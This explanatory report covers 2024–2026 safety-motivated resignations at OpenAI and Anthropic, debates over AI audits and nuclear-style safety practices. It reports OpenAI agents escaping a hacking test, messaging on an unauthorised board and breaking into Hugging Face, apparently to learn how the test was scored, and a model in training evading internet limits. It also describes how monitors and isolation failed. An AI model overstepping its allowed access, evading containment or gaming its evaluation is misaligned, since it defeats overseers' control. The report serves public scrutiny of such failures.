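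Steven Adler, a safety researcher, also left late in 2024, after four years, but did not announce it until 27 January 2025. He wrote on X that a race to AGI was "a very risky gamble, with huge downside", according to Fortune (2025). "No lab has a solution to AI alignment today," he added, and the faster the labs raced, the less likely anyone was to find one in time. A single working method at any lab would have disproved his claim that none had a solution. His claim about racing concerns whether labs are on track, and it means that a careful company could still fail because its rivals move too fast. In the example of the two labs, racing brings AGI sooner for both.

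A lab could reply that it learns about alignment by building stronger models, so moving faster also improves its safety research. OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment depends partly on this idea. Adler's conclusion holds only if capabilities speed up more than safety research does.

Krueger reported to Brundage, Campbell worked with him for years, and Adler commented on a draft of his farewell post. The four probably discussed their worries with one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent judgements would be. But they emphasised different problems, and Krueger had made her decision before the public arguments began.

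### A shorter deadline

Brundage became more alarmed within two months. In December 2024, on the day OpenAI announced o3, a model with much stronger results in mathematics and programming, he wrote in *Time's Up for AI Policy* that AI surpassing people in nearly every cognitive domain was "almost certain" to be built and deployed within the next few years. He did not expect a shortage of ideas, chips or energy to prevent this unless there was a war or a catastrophic incident. He thought society was much more likely to run out of time to prepare.

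Brundage wrote that the labs had no hidden insight that explained their staff's confidence, and that the evidence was "all in the open". His former job is therefore not a strong reason to trust his forecast, which depends on whether public trends continue. He also admitted that he had no airtight argument. He had better private evidence about the gaps in OpenAI's preparations.

Brundage also wrote that, before 2026 at the latest, the United States needed comprehensive AI regulation and far more government expertise, and companies needed dramatic improvements in their safety culture and processes. He wanted security to come first, because nobody can govern a model after someone has leaked or stolen it. Congress passed no comprehensive law by the end of 2025, and California's SB 53 was much narrower than what he had asked for. In late September 2026, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an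 AI model is safe* (2026) reported that the White House's new agreement with AI companies signalled no government regulation for now.

By Brundage's own standard, the world was behind schedule. He had not revised his October 2024 judgement in the labs' favour, but his view of the time available had changed. That change bears on whether anyone was on track, a question he had left open.

### Independent audits

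After leaving OpenAI, Brundage worked on a problem he had described in his farewell post, that a lab cannot easily prove it is safe without giving away its secrets. In 2025 he co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that launched publicly in January 2026. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reported that it had raised $7.5 million and quoted him as saying he had learned at OpenAI that "companies are figuring out the norms". He told Fortune (2026) that AI companies write their own rules, and he thought insurers and customers could push them to accept audits.

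In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage argued that companies should not assess their own safety, whether AI is an ordinary technology or an exceptionally dangerous one. He had asked several AI systems to score how closely outsiders scrutinise different technologies. AI scored well below technologies that could kill far fewer people in one accident. This is weak evidence, and he told readers not to take the details too seriously.

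*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gave a fuller account of the idea. Adler was one of its 48 authors. The paper defines an audit as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors need deep, secure access to non-public information to do this. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, with higher levels giving more confidence in the findings. It recommends the first as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal.

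The auditors would examine the whole company, including how it uses AI internally, protects its information and makes decisions about safety. Brundage made the same case for auditing organisations instead of individual models in a *Scaling Laws* interview (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026), which also discussed weaknesses in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Audits this broad would cover most of the factual disputes in the insiders' accounts. An auditor with access to records could find out how much computing power Superalignment received, who could copy OpenAI's models, or whether a safety board had approved a test on users.

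AVERI's first pilot was much smaller. Evaluators usually have to send their questions to a company's computers, where the company could read them and train a model to pass. Companies will not hand over their models to evaluators. In August 2026 AVERI and Google tried a way to keep both the questions and the model private, using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. Both parties approved the code in advance, then put the encrypted questions and the encrypted model into a protected area of a computer that neither could look inside. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers, and it sent Google a confidential report.

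MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes several limits of the pilot. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services helped verify that the protected area was genuine. Nobody published a score. The test dealt with harmful answers from one inexpensive model and did not examine Google's security or decision-making. It shows that one obstacle to auditing may be manageable, but it provides little evidence about whether Google is ready for AGI.

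Lawmakers have begun to require audits. AVERI endorsed the bill that became SB 315 in Illinois, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028 it will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits and publish summaries. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed laws setting standards for verification organisations and creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The companies that signed the White House agreement that month promised to work with an external auditor or evaluator. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reported that by November OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that would place outside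 evaluators inside the labs.

An auditor who depends on a company's money may hesitate to criticise it. Scholl's *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares AI auditors with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their bundles of loans, and could go to a competitor if one agency would not give the top grade. Scholl was criticising a plan by the nonprofit Fathom to give developers some protection from lawsuits if they chose to be certified by licensed private verifiers. Fathom is one of AVERI's funders.

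Brundage shares some of this worry and cites financial auditing as a warning. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but it accepts donations from other employees and API credits from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It took no payment for the Google pilot. To finance audits on a larger scale, he has suggested a common industry fund, or a rule that companies may pay their auditors but not choose them. This rule would stop a company from choosing a lenient auditor, which was the main problem with the rating agencies. He has also proposed a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal.

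Independence would not give auditors the power to make a company act. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, argues that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools. One such tool would be a regulator able to delay a launch. The tests also have limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the settings in which researchers test a model. Auditors could confirm that a lab followed its own rules without knowing whether those rules would keep AGI under control.

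## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the colleagues who agreed with him, September 2026

For two years, most of the AI company staff who resigned in protest had left OpenAI. Anthropic, which had always presented itself as the more careful company, had largely avoided such criticism. Jacob Coxon moved there from OpenAI in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He resigned after four months and said he was leaving the AI industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives."

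Coxon posted the thread on Tuesday 8 September 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, mistakenly dates it to Monday, which would be 7 September. Revkin (2026), in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, copied the whole thread and wrote that Coxon had posted it "this evening". Revkin last edited the page at 02:39 UTC on 9 September, when it was still Tuesday evening in the United States. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) also gives late Tuesday.

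Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton who had studied mathematics, had spent about three years on pretraining and held no safety post at either company. He had no special knowledge of how well alignment techniques worked. His four months at Anthropic were also a short time to learn how its leaders behave under pressure. But he could compare two labs from the inside, whereas William Saunders and Miles Brundage had judged labs where they had never worked.

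### What Coxon argued

Coxon began by writing that AI companies would soon have superhuman systems able to "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources". In a Wall Street Journal interview republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, he said that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". He feared that self-improving systems might become advanced enough to refuse commands.

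Coxon's job is a good reason to take him seriously on the pace of AI progress. On the day he resigned, OpenAI briefed reporters on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models, which gave his view some support. But whether AI gets out of control also depends on how well people can supervise it, and he knew less about that than Anthropic's alignment researchers.

Coxon wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade ends. He said executives and senior researchers chose their words in the press to sound sensible, but expressed fear to him in private. This is a factual claim about other people's views, which they could confirm or deny. It was only partly new, since Helen Toner had told senators two years earlier how high Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of catastrophe.

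Coxon's main accusation, that neither company acts responsibly, is a judgement, not based on any broken rule or skipped test. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would happen later because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it is under, not fake.

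According to the Wall Street Journal interview, Coxon found Anthropic's safety efforts earnest but had come to believe that no company can responsibly develop AGI unless governments intervene or the industry slows down together. Every lab fails this standard, even one that follows all its own rules, so his verdict reveals little about Anthropic in particular. Someone could accept all his facts and still think it responsible to take part if the alternative were leaving the field to worse companies. Many people at Anthropic hold this view, as Coxon knew.

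He gave different explanations for the two companies. At OpenAI, he wrote, many people "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He had worked there for most of his career, so he had probably talked to many colleagues, but pretraining researchers may not be typical of the company. At least one very senior person, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, had absorbed the stakes and had called for "extreme caution" only days earlier. "Many" allows for such exceptions, and it is hard to say more without a survey of the staff.

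Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly. Anthropic's policy is evidence for this. In February 2026 the company removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks of its models. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) summarises the company's reasoning that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate and the industry would become less safe.

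He also thought the belief was sometimes exaggerated. He told Axios that there was "maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" among his colleagues, and that this helped justify pushing ahead. If he is right, Anthropic is racing partly against rivals that are less reckless than it believes. Brundage had described a similar mistrust between labs in 2024.

He also argued that anyone trying to solve alignment in a hurry needs extraordinary confidence that no better course is available. This puts the burden of proof on the companies, and it would do so even if they were very likely to succeed. He called the final push towards superintelligence a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack", referring to the messaging service that Anthropic's staff use to discuss what their models can do. He told the Journal it was "kind of insane" that the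 work happened on engineers' laptops in San Francisco and not in a desert bunker, as in the Manhattan Project. The comparison supports security and public authority better than it supports caution, since the Manhattan Project was itself a race to build a weapon before a rival did.

Coxon was more hopeful about cooperation. He thought warning shots, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had made it more viable for American labs to agree to pace their work. He did not think the world was on track to prevent a global race, and wrote that preventing one might take measures with significant downsides, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He had signed the July statement in which more than a thousand lab employees asked for a way to slow AI development.

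He ended by asking researchers still at the labs whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". He urged them to consider calling for different conditions instead of quietly carrying on because the work was happening anyway, but he did not tell them to resign.

### Hubinger's and Marks's replies

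Two Anthropic employees who knew much more about alignment than Coxon replied to him publicly within hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence and that the company was "not clearly on track" to find one.

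Hubinger repeated Coxon's words "earnestly believe", which suggests he agreed with the claim about what AI developers think. He did not say that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, and "trying its best" suggests the opposite. Coxon wrote of the end of the decade, about four years away, without giving a probability, while Hubinger's estimate covers ten years.

In a clarification reported in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, Hubinger said he thought the risk from present models was low, as Anthropic had written in its latest Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its own systems. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than the company had expected.

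Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is the strongest evidence to come out of the episode. Whether an alignment method exists is a question of fact, and because he leads Anthropic's alignment research, he is about as well placed as anyone to answer it for his own company. He also had little to gain by volunteering the answer, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Brundage had left open whether any lab was on course to be ready in time. Hubinger was pessimistic about that too, though "not clearly on track" is milder than a prediction of failure.

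Hubinger's 10% is much weaker evidence, because it is a personal estimate with no published calculation behind it. Nolan points out that it is close to a figure from a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems. But the survey set no ten-year limit, so Hubinger's estimate is more alarming.

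Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on overseeing AI systems, also wrote a thread, noting first that he was not speaking for the company. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or similarly bad outcomes, possibly in the next few years, but keep building it because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He added that researchers could not yet reliably align these systems and had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

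The word "nudge" fairly describes the difficulty. Training makes good behaviour more common, but a developer needs to know that a powerful system will not behave badly on the rare occasion when it matters. Marks gave the example of the summer's security incidents, in which models from several developers hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies "even though no one asked them to do this". The developers had trained all of these models to behave well, so the incidents show that current methods leave gaps, though not that better methods are out of reach.

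Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This supports Coxon's account of worried executives, and a staff survey could test Marks's claim. Senior people may be more concerned because they know more. It may also be that Anthropic's founders were unusually worried about AI from the start and still hold the senior jobs, in which case the pattern would reflect who founded the company more than anything its leaders have since learned.

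### How personal views became the company's

Some reports turned these posts into admissions by Anthropic. An AI-generated summary at the top of the Straits Times article says the company "admits that it lacks a clear plan to control superintelligent AI". The article itself, from the news agency AFP, correctly attributes the view to Hubinger. Stanciuc calls Hubinger a "serving executive", although he leads a field of research. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, treats Hubinger and Marks as "representatives" of the company and writes that they declared they had no interest in stopping, but Marks had explained why companies keep going.

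Hubinger wrote that "we do not yet have a plan", and "we" could have meant Anthropic, its alignment researchers or the whole field. This made it easier to mistake his view for the company's. But he posted on his own account and labelled the probability as his personal opinion. He attributed only two claims to the company, that present models carry low risk and that self-improvement is arriving faster than expected. A reader can accept his expert judgment that no plan exists without assuming that Anthropic has officially said so.

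### Anthropic's answer

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded to the Associated Press (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). An Anthropic spokesperson later told City AM that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about AI's "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks" (*Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). The company pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy and its tests for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology.

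Coxon had accepted that Anthropic's efforts were earnest, so the spokesperson's statement answered a charge he had not made. Having the strongest safeguards in the industry is little comfort to someone who thinks the whole industry is unsafe. The statement, as City AM quoted it, also did not address Hubinger's point about superintelligence. The policy supports Anthropic's case less than it would have a year earlier, because it no longer contains the pledge to stop.

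City AM notes that the Financial Times had reported that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did not get access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The British government replied that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic. Anthropic may have tested the model thoroughly itself, but the institute could not check the results before the release.

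The spokesperson agreed with Coxon about cooperation, saying that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable way to work together to pace how we release powerful models". "Lawful" probably refers to competition law, which can forbid rivals to agree on how fast they release products. But the statement covers releases, while Coxon mainly feared what happens before a release, when a company trains a model and uses it internally to build the next one. Amodei came closer to Coxon's position four days after the resignation, in an essay calling on companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities.

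OpenAI's conduct that summer supported both sides of the argument. In August it halted training of its latest models for two weeks and resumed under tighter controls, which a company that was only racing would not have done. But the pause was short, and on the day Coxon resigned, Nolan reports, OpenAI told reporters that it had started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model, on 28 August.

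### The sceptics

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and many of the replies were hostile. The most common objection was that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI want to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favour today's leading companies. This suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion.

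The critics' argument that these warnings are marketing fits Coxon badly, since he left before any of his Anthropic shares had vested and told people to consider resisting the work. It fits Hubinger only a little better. A frightening product may impress some investors, but someone promoting the company would be unlikely to add that it has no plan for making the next one safe. The argument is stronger against executives' official statements, which go through press offices first.

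Axios thought the warnings worth publicising but called them vague and "impossible to validate or appraise". That is true of a forecast of extinction but less true of the claims about what staff believe and whether Anthropic has a plan, because the company could survey staff anonymously and publish any plan it has.

Others complained that there was nothing new in the thread. Gizmodo called it "not-at-all breaking news" and noted that Coxon acknowledged he was revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe. Forlini (2026), an AI reporter at Fortune, wrote that Coxon had failed to answer the essential question of what people are supposed to do. He did propose agreements between labs and perhaps a temporary ban on improving models, but these are steps for companies and governments, and most of the people who read his posts work for neither.

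Newport raised the most substantial technical objection. He thinks that when Hubinger says "AI" he means agents built on language models. Such an agent is an ordinary program that sends a model a description of its goal and situation, carries out whatever the model suggests, and repeats. Millions of software developers use agents every day without disaster. As far as Newport can tell, the summer's attacks came from an unusual type of agent that had hacking tools, a model with its guardrails removed and few checks on its actions, and that ran for long periods without supervision. He does not believe that such agents can become superintelligent on their own, and he thinks the companies could stop building them with almost no loss of revenue, though he gives no figures.

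If Newport is right, Coxon's forecast is wrong. But Newport criticizes the companies at least as harshly as Coxon does, and also accuses them of rushing ahead recklessly with dangerous systems. The harmlessness of today's coding agents is weak evidence against Hubinger's view, because he had already agreed that the risk from present models was low. Newport and Hubinger disagree about whether language models can improve themselves into something far more powerful, and neither could settle that in a few paragraphs.

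Darren Jones, a British politician, called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence the day after the resignation. He said opinions ranged from fears of "the end of humanity" to claims of "marketing hype" before the companies go public. "Either way, governments must now step in," he wrote.

### Mrinank Sharma's departure in February

Another Anthropic researcher, Mrinank Sharma, had left with a public warning earlier that year. Sharma, who joined in 2023, announced his resignation on X on 9 February 2026, according to NE Herald's *'World in peril'*. His letter referred to the poets Rainer Maria Rilke and William Stafford, and he planned to study poetry. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* mocked the letter's vagueness and footnotes.

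Sharma wrote that he was proud of his work and had achieved what he hoped to at the company. AI was only one of several dangers that worried him. Coxon was far more direct. He named companies and gave a reason for the danger and a rough date, which is probably why his warning was the one that spread.

Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* quotes a passage from Sharma's letter about working at Anthropic, in which he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" and that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". In that passage he did not say that anyone had given in to the pressure or name a decision that had gone wrong, though commentators guessed that compromises on safety had driven him out.

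Coxon's statement that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety does not contradict this, because he had been there for only four months and did different work. Sharma had led safety research at the company and worked there for more than two years, so he was much better placed to know whether the pressure had ever changed a decision. An example from him, even with confidential details removed, would be better evidence on that question than anything in Coxon's thread.

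## David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI's safety culture, October 2026

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI less than four weeks after Jacob Coxon, whose job had been to make models stronger. Robinson had overseen the safety reports that the company publishes with its models and had written many of its rules. On Saturday 3 October 2026 The Atlantic published his essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". In its opening, which Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes, Robinson conceded that such resignations had become "something of a cliché". He agreed with others who had left that the companies were not nearly careful enough. But he wanted to go deeper than particular rules or new laws and discuss the culture, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay and its reception.

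### The framework he helped to write

After three and a half years, Robinson was by his own account one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees. He led transparency work on the Safety Systems team, whose head, Johannes Heidecke, had left in July, according to Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left*. By the time Robinson left, OpenAI's launch reports were long. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published a month earlier, has sections on jailbreaks, on whether the model obeys restrictions, and on unplanned communication between agents. It also has more than 25 pages on how well people can monitor what the model is doing.

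He also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, though The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* credits him only with helping to draft it. OpenAI adopted the first version in December 2023 and replaced it with the current one in April 2025. Under the current version, the company tracks abilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it would make an existing route to such harm easier, and "Critical" if it would open a new one. The company must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model, and for a Critical one it needs them during development too.

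An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide what to do. In 2025 OpenAI put all governance of this work under the group, whose chair changes every year, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The framework sets out what staff should measure and who decides, but its effect depends on how carefully people measure and how willing the leaders are to wait.

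### The argument against trial and error

Robinson criticized iterative deployment, the approach that Altman and Brockman had defended in their reply to Leike. OpenAI explained its reasons for the approach in a 2025 document, which Mowshowitz quotes and disputes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The company had once imagined AGI as a sudden leap, which would have called for great caution with much weaker systems. It now expected a series of gradually stronger systems, and thought the best way to make each one safe was to learn from the one before it.

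Miles Brundage objected at the time to OpenAI's account of its history. In 2019 OpenAI had released an early language model, GPT-2, in stages because it feared misuse, and by 2025 it was presenting this as a product of the older view. Brundage replied that the staged release had been iterative deployment (Nolan 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He feared that the company was shifting the burden of proof, so that worried staff would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone acted.

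Robinson accepted that finding and fixing problems after release had worked for chatbots. A chatbot's bad answer usually reaches one person, who can ignore it, and the company can then correct the model. Agents take actions in the world, so they may do damage before anybody notices. He wrote that relying on this method "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026), and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable.

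The argument holds even if failures become rarer. Suppose a company has ten incidents a year that each do $1 million of damage, then improves its safeguards until it has only one a year. If stronger models mean that one incident does $100 million of damage, the yearly damage has risen tenfold while its safety record appears to have improved.

Robinson then cited Paul Christiano, who had warned on joining OpenAI's board that rapid progress could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. If that happened, OpenAI might not have a next version in which to apply the lesson. Robinson wrote that OpenAI needed "something much closer to perfection the first time", as quoted in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*.

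This last step depends on timing. A week later Robinson told NPR that he was most worried about a loss of control, which he thought was "still a little ways out", according to the transcript in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026). Nobody knows in advance which failure will be the first irreversible one, and a company would need years to build the kind of safety organisation Robinson had in mind. That weakens the possible defence that OpenAI should go on learning from its failures because today's are still recoverable.

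He blamed the culture for OpenAI's reluctance to change. People who have succeeded through extreme confidence, he argued, do not naturally have the humility this work needs, and their approach to safety starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". As evidence, 爱范儿 reports, he said that in all his time at OpenAI he never met a colleague with experience of safety in aviation, nuclear power or the financial system.

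### The attack on Hugging Face

Robinson's main evidence was an incident that OpenAI had already disclosed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a closed environment where the company was testing how well they could hack, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

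METR published its independent investigation in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test, not to steal the answers. Either way, they were pursuing a good result by means their developers had not intended, which is the danger William Saunders described to the Senate in 2024.

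OpenAI published its first findings within days of tracing the attack. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thanked the company and said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret", according to Common Dreams. David Krueger, who founded the campaign group Evitable, refused to praise OpenAI for its openness and said he would celebrate "when they stop putting my life at risk".

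Robinson's other example came from September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. A model in training got past the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down automatically, although OpenAI had designed it to. He also mentioned that Anthropic had switched off some of its own safeguards by mistake, so he did not treat OpenAI as uniquely careless.

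These incidents are good evidence that OpenAI lacked adequate layers of protection. In July, the barriers between agents and the barrier around the test all failed, and OpenAI didn't trace the attack to its own systems until a week later. The incidents are weaker evidence about culture, since a careful organisation can also suffer a bad failure. On culture, Robinson's experience matters more than his examples. He wrote that such mistakes were typical because of "the speed and flexibility with which people operate", according to The Straits Times. He had worked on twelve launches, so he could judge whether such mistakes were typical, but he gave no count of smaller mistakes that would let outsiders judge too.

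The July attack also showed a limit of the framework. OpenAI's rule for High models concerns protection before deployment, but these agents were still being tested. The stricter rule for development applies only to Critical models, and OpenAI first gave a model that rating, for cybersecurity, on 1 September.

### Redundancy and safety cases

Redundancy means having more protections than a system needs when everything works, so that one failure does not cause an accident. Robinson's example is a tired aircraft mechanic who ticks the wrong box, a mistake that other checks should catch before anyone is hurt. Nuclear plants apply the same principle to machines. A reactor may have four separate sensors for a dangerous condition and shut itself down when any two detect it. One broken sensor then cannot prevent a necessary shutdown or cause a false one, and the shutdown does not depend on operators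 noticing an alarm. OpenAI's monitoring in September fell short of this standard because it depended on people to act on the warning.

The value of an extra safety layer depends on whether the layers fail independently. If a barrier lets through one escape attempt in 100 and a separate monitor misses one in 100, both will fail about once in 10,000 attempts. That calculation doesn't hold if one cause can defeat both. In 2011, the tsunami at Fukushima flooded nearly all of the plant's backup generators at once.

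Operators in some hazardous industries also have to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain required this of offshore oil companies after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI asks whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards are adequate. For a safety case, it would start from a claim, such as "no agent in this test can harm anyone outside the company", and list everything that must be true for the claim to hold, including that the agents cannot communicate with each other. The company would have to produce evidence for each item, and a reviewer would challenge the weakest.

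A safety case for the July test might have exposed the faulty isolation, but only if the people writing it had looked hard for faults. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing its safety case had missed serious dangers because they assumed the aircraft was safe. Robinson's point about optimism applies here, because a company can follow a borrowed procedure without adopting the habits that make it useful.

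### What nuclear engineers know about their hazards

Nuclear engineers understand how a reactor fails much better than AI researchers understand how a model fails. They know that the fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, which makes a loss of cooling one of the main dangers. They use decades of records on how often pumps and valves break to estimate how often an accident would damage the reactor core. American regulators use a benchmark of once in 10,000 years of operation. Airliner designers work to a stricter standard, with a catastrophic failure of a system expected less than once in a billion flight hours.

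No AI company could calculate such a figure for loss of control with any confidence. There is no agreed list of the ways a model can go wrong, and Robinson wrote that the field lacks a full definition of alignment. Testing reveals less about a model than about reactor equipment, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. A capable agent can also search for gaps between the layers of protection. Reactor designs last for decades, whereas OpenAI replaces its best model every few months.

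Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* points out that the nuclear and aviation industries learned much of what they know through disasters that killed thousands of people. A supporter of iterative deployment could argue that the Hugging Face attack taught the same lesson with less harm. Robinson answered that an irreversible loss of control would do far more harm than any single meltdown. If he is right, AI companies have to become as careful as the nuclear industry without first having similar accidents.

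Some of the industry's methods don't require a theory of how models fail. A lab can give several people the power to stop a test, make shutdown automatic, investigate near misses, and separate the staff who approve a test from those who want its results. All of these measures would have been relevant in July and September.

Robinson recognised that redundancy would still not be enough for systems that are better at escaping than people are at containing them. He asked for a new science of alignment as well as expertise from other industries, and wanted it before anyone builds models significantly more capable than today's. Once a system is more capable than its makers, he told NPR, "we need it to want to do the right thing". Other industries' safety practices cannot provide a way to do that, so here he was asking for the same missing method as Jan Leike and Saunders. He also acknowledged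 that he was still working out how his proposals would operate in practice, according to C5N's *Renunció otro especialista en seguridad de OpenAI*.

### How people received the essay

Many readers judged Robinson more than his argument. On the forum Hacker News, where the essay drew 146 comments, some complained that a new resignation letter appeared every two weeks. Others suspected the essay was publicity for OpenAI's planned share listing, and one person on X wanted everyone who left an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how much equity they held and had sold. The question is fair, since equity may explain why Robinson could afford to speak, but it has no bearing on whether OpenAI's monitoring shut a model down. J. Nathan Matias, who knows Robinson, considered the resignation significant because of Robinson's character. People should take notice, Matias (2026) wrote, when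 Robinson "decides a problem is too endemic to solve from the inside".

Jerry Kaplan, an AI expert and entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, rejects the premise that makes Robinson's argument urgent, which is that AI could wipe out humanity. In an interview with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he called this "a made-up risk" that came mainly from science fiction, and ranked it with an alien landing. Anyone who agrees with him has much less reason to demand near perfection at the first attempt, but still has reason to want better protection against break-ins like the one in July, which did not require superintelligence.

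The essay appeared a day after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted with three safety researchers, whom the company accused of mishandling sensitive information and breaking its policies. Joshua Achiam, who was OpenAI's chief futurist until he left in July, wrote that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but that OpenAI needed to explain what kind of information could justify such a drastic step. Nobody has reported a connection between the dismissals and Robinson's departure.

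### OpenAI's reply and its record

An OpenAI spokesperson said "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", and that the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage and secure. OpenAI also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training.

The July attack is strong evidence against the claim that OpenAI keeps its models within what it can manage. The claim about pausing is true, and the company paused on a large scale twice in two months.

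| When | What OpenAI stopped | What came before | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to deploy, for two weeks; its largest planned training run, until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack | Training resumed under tighter controls |
| 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Training and tool-using internal work with its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | Training resumed without internet access |
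| Late September 2026 | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its instructions in internal tests | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

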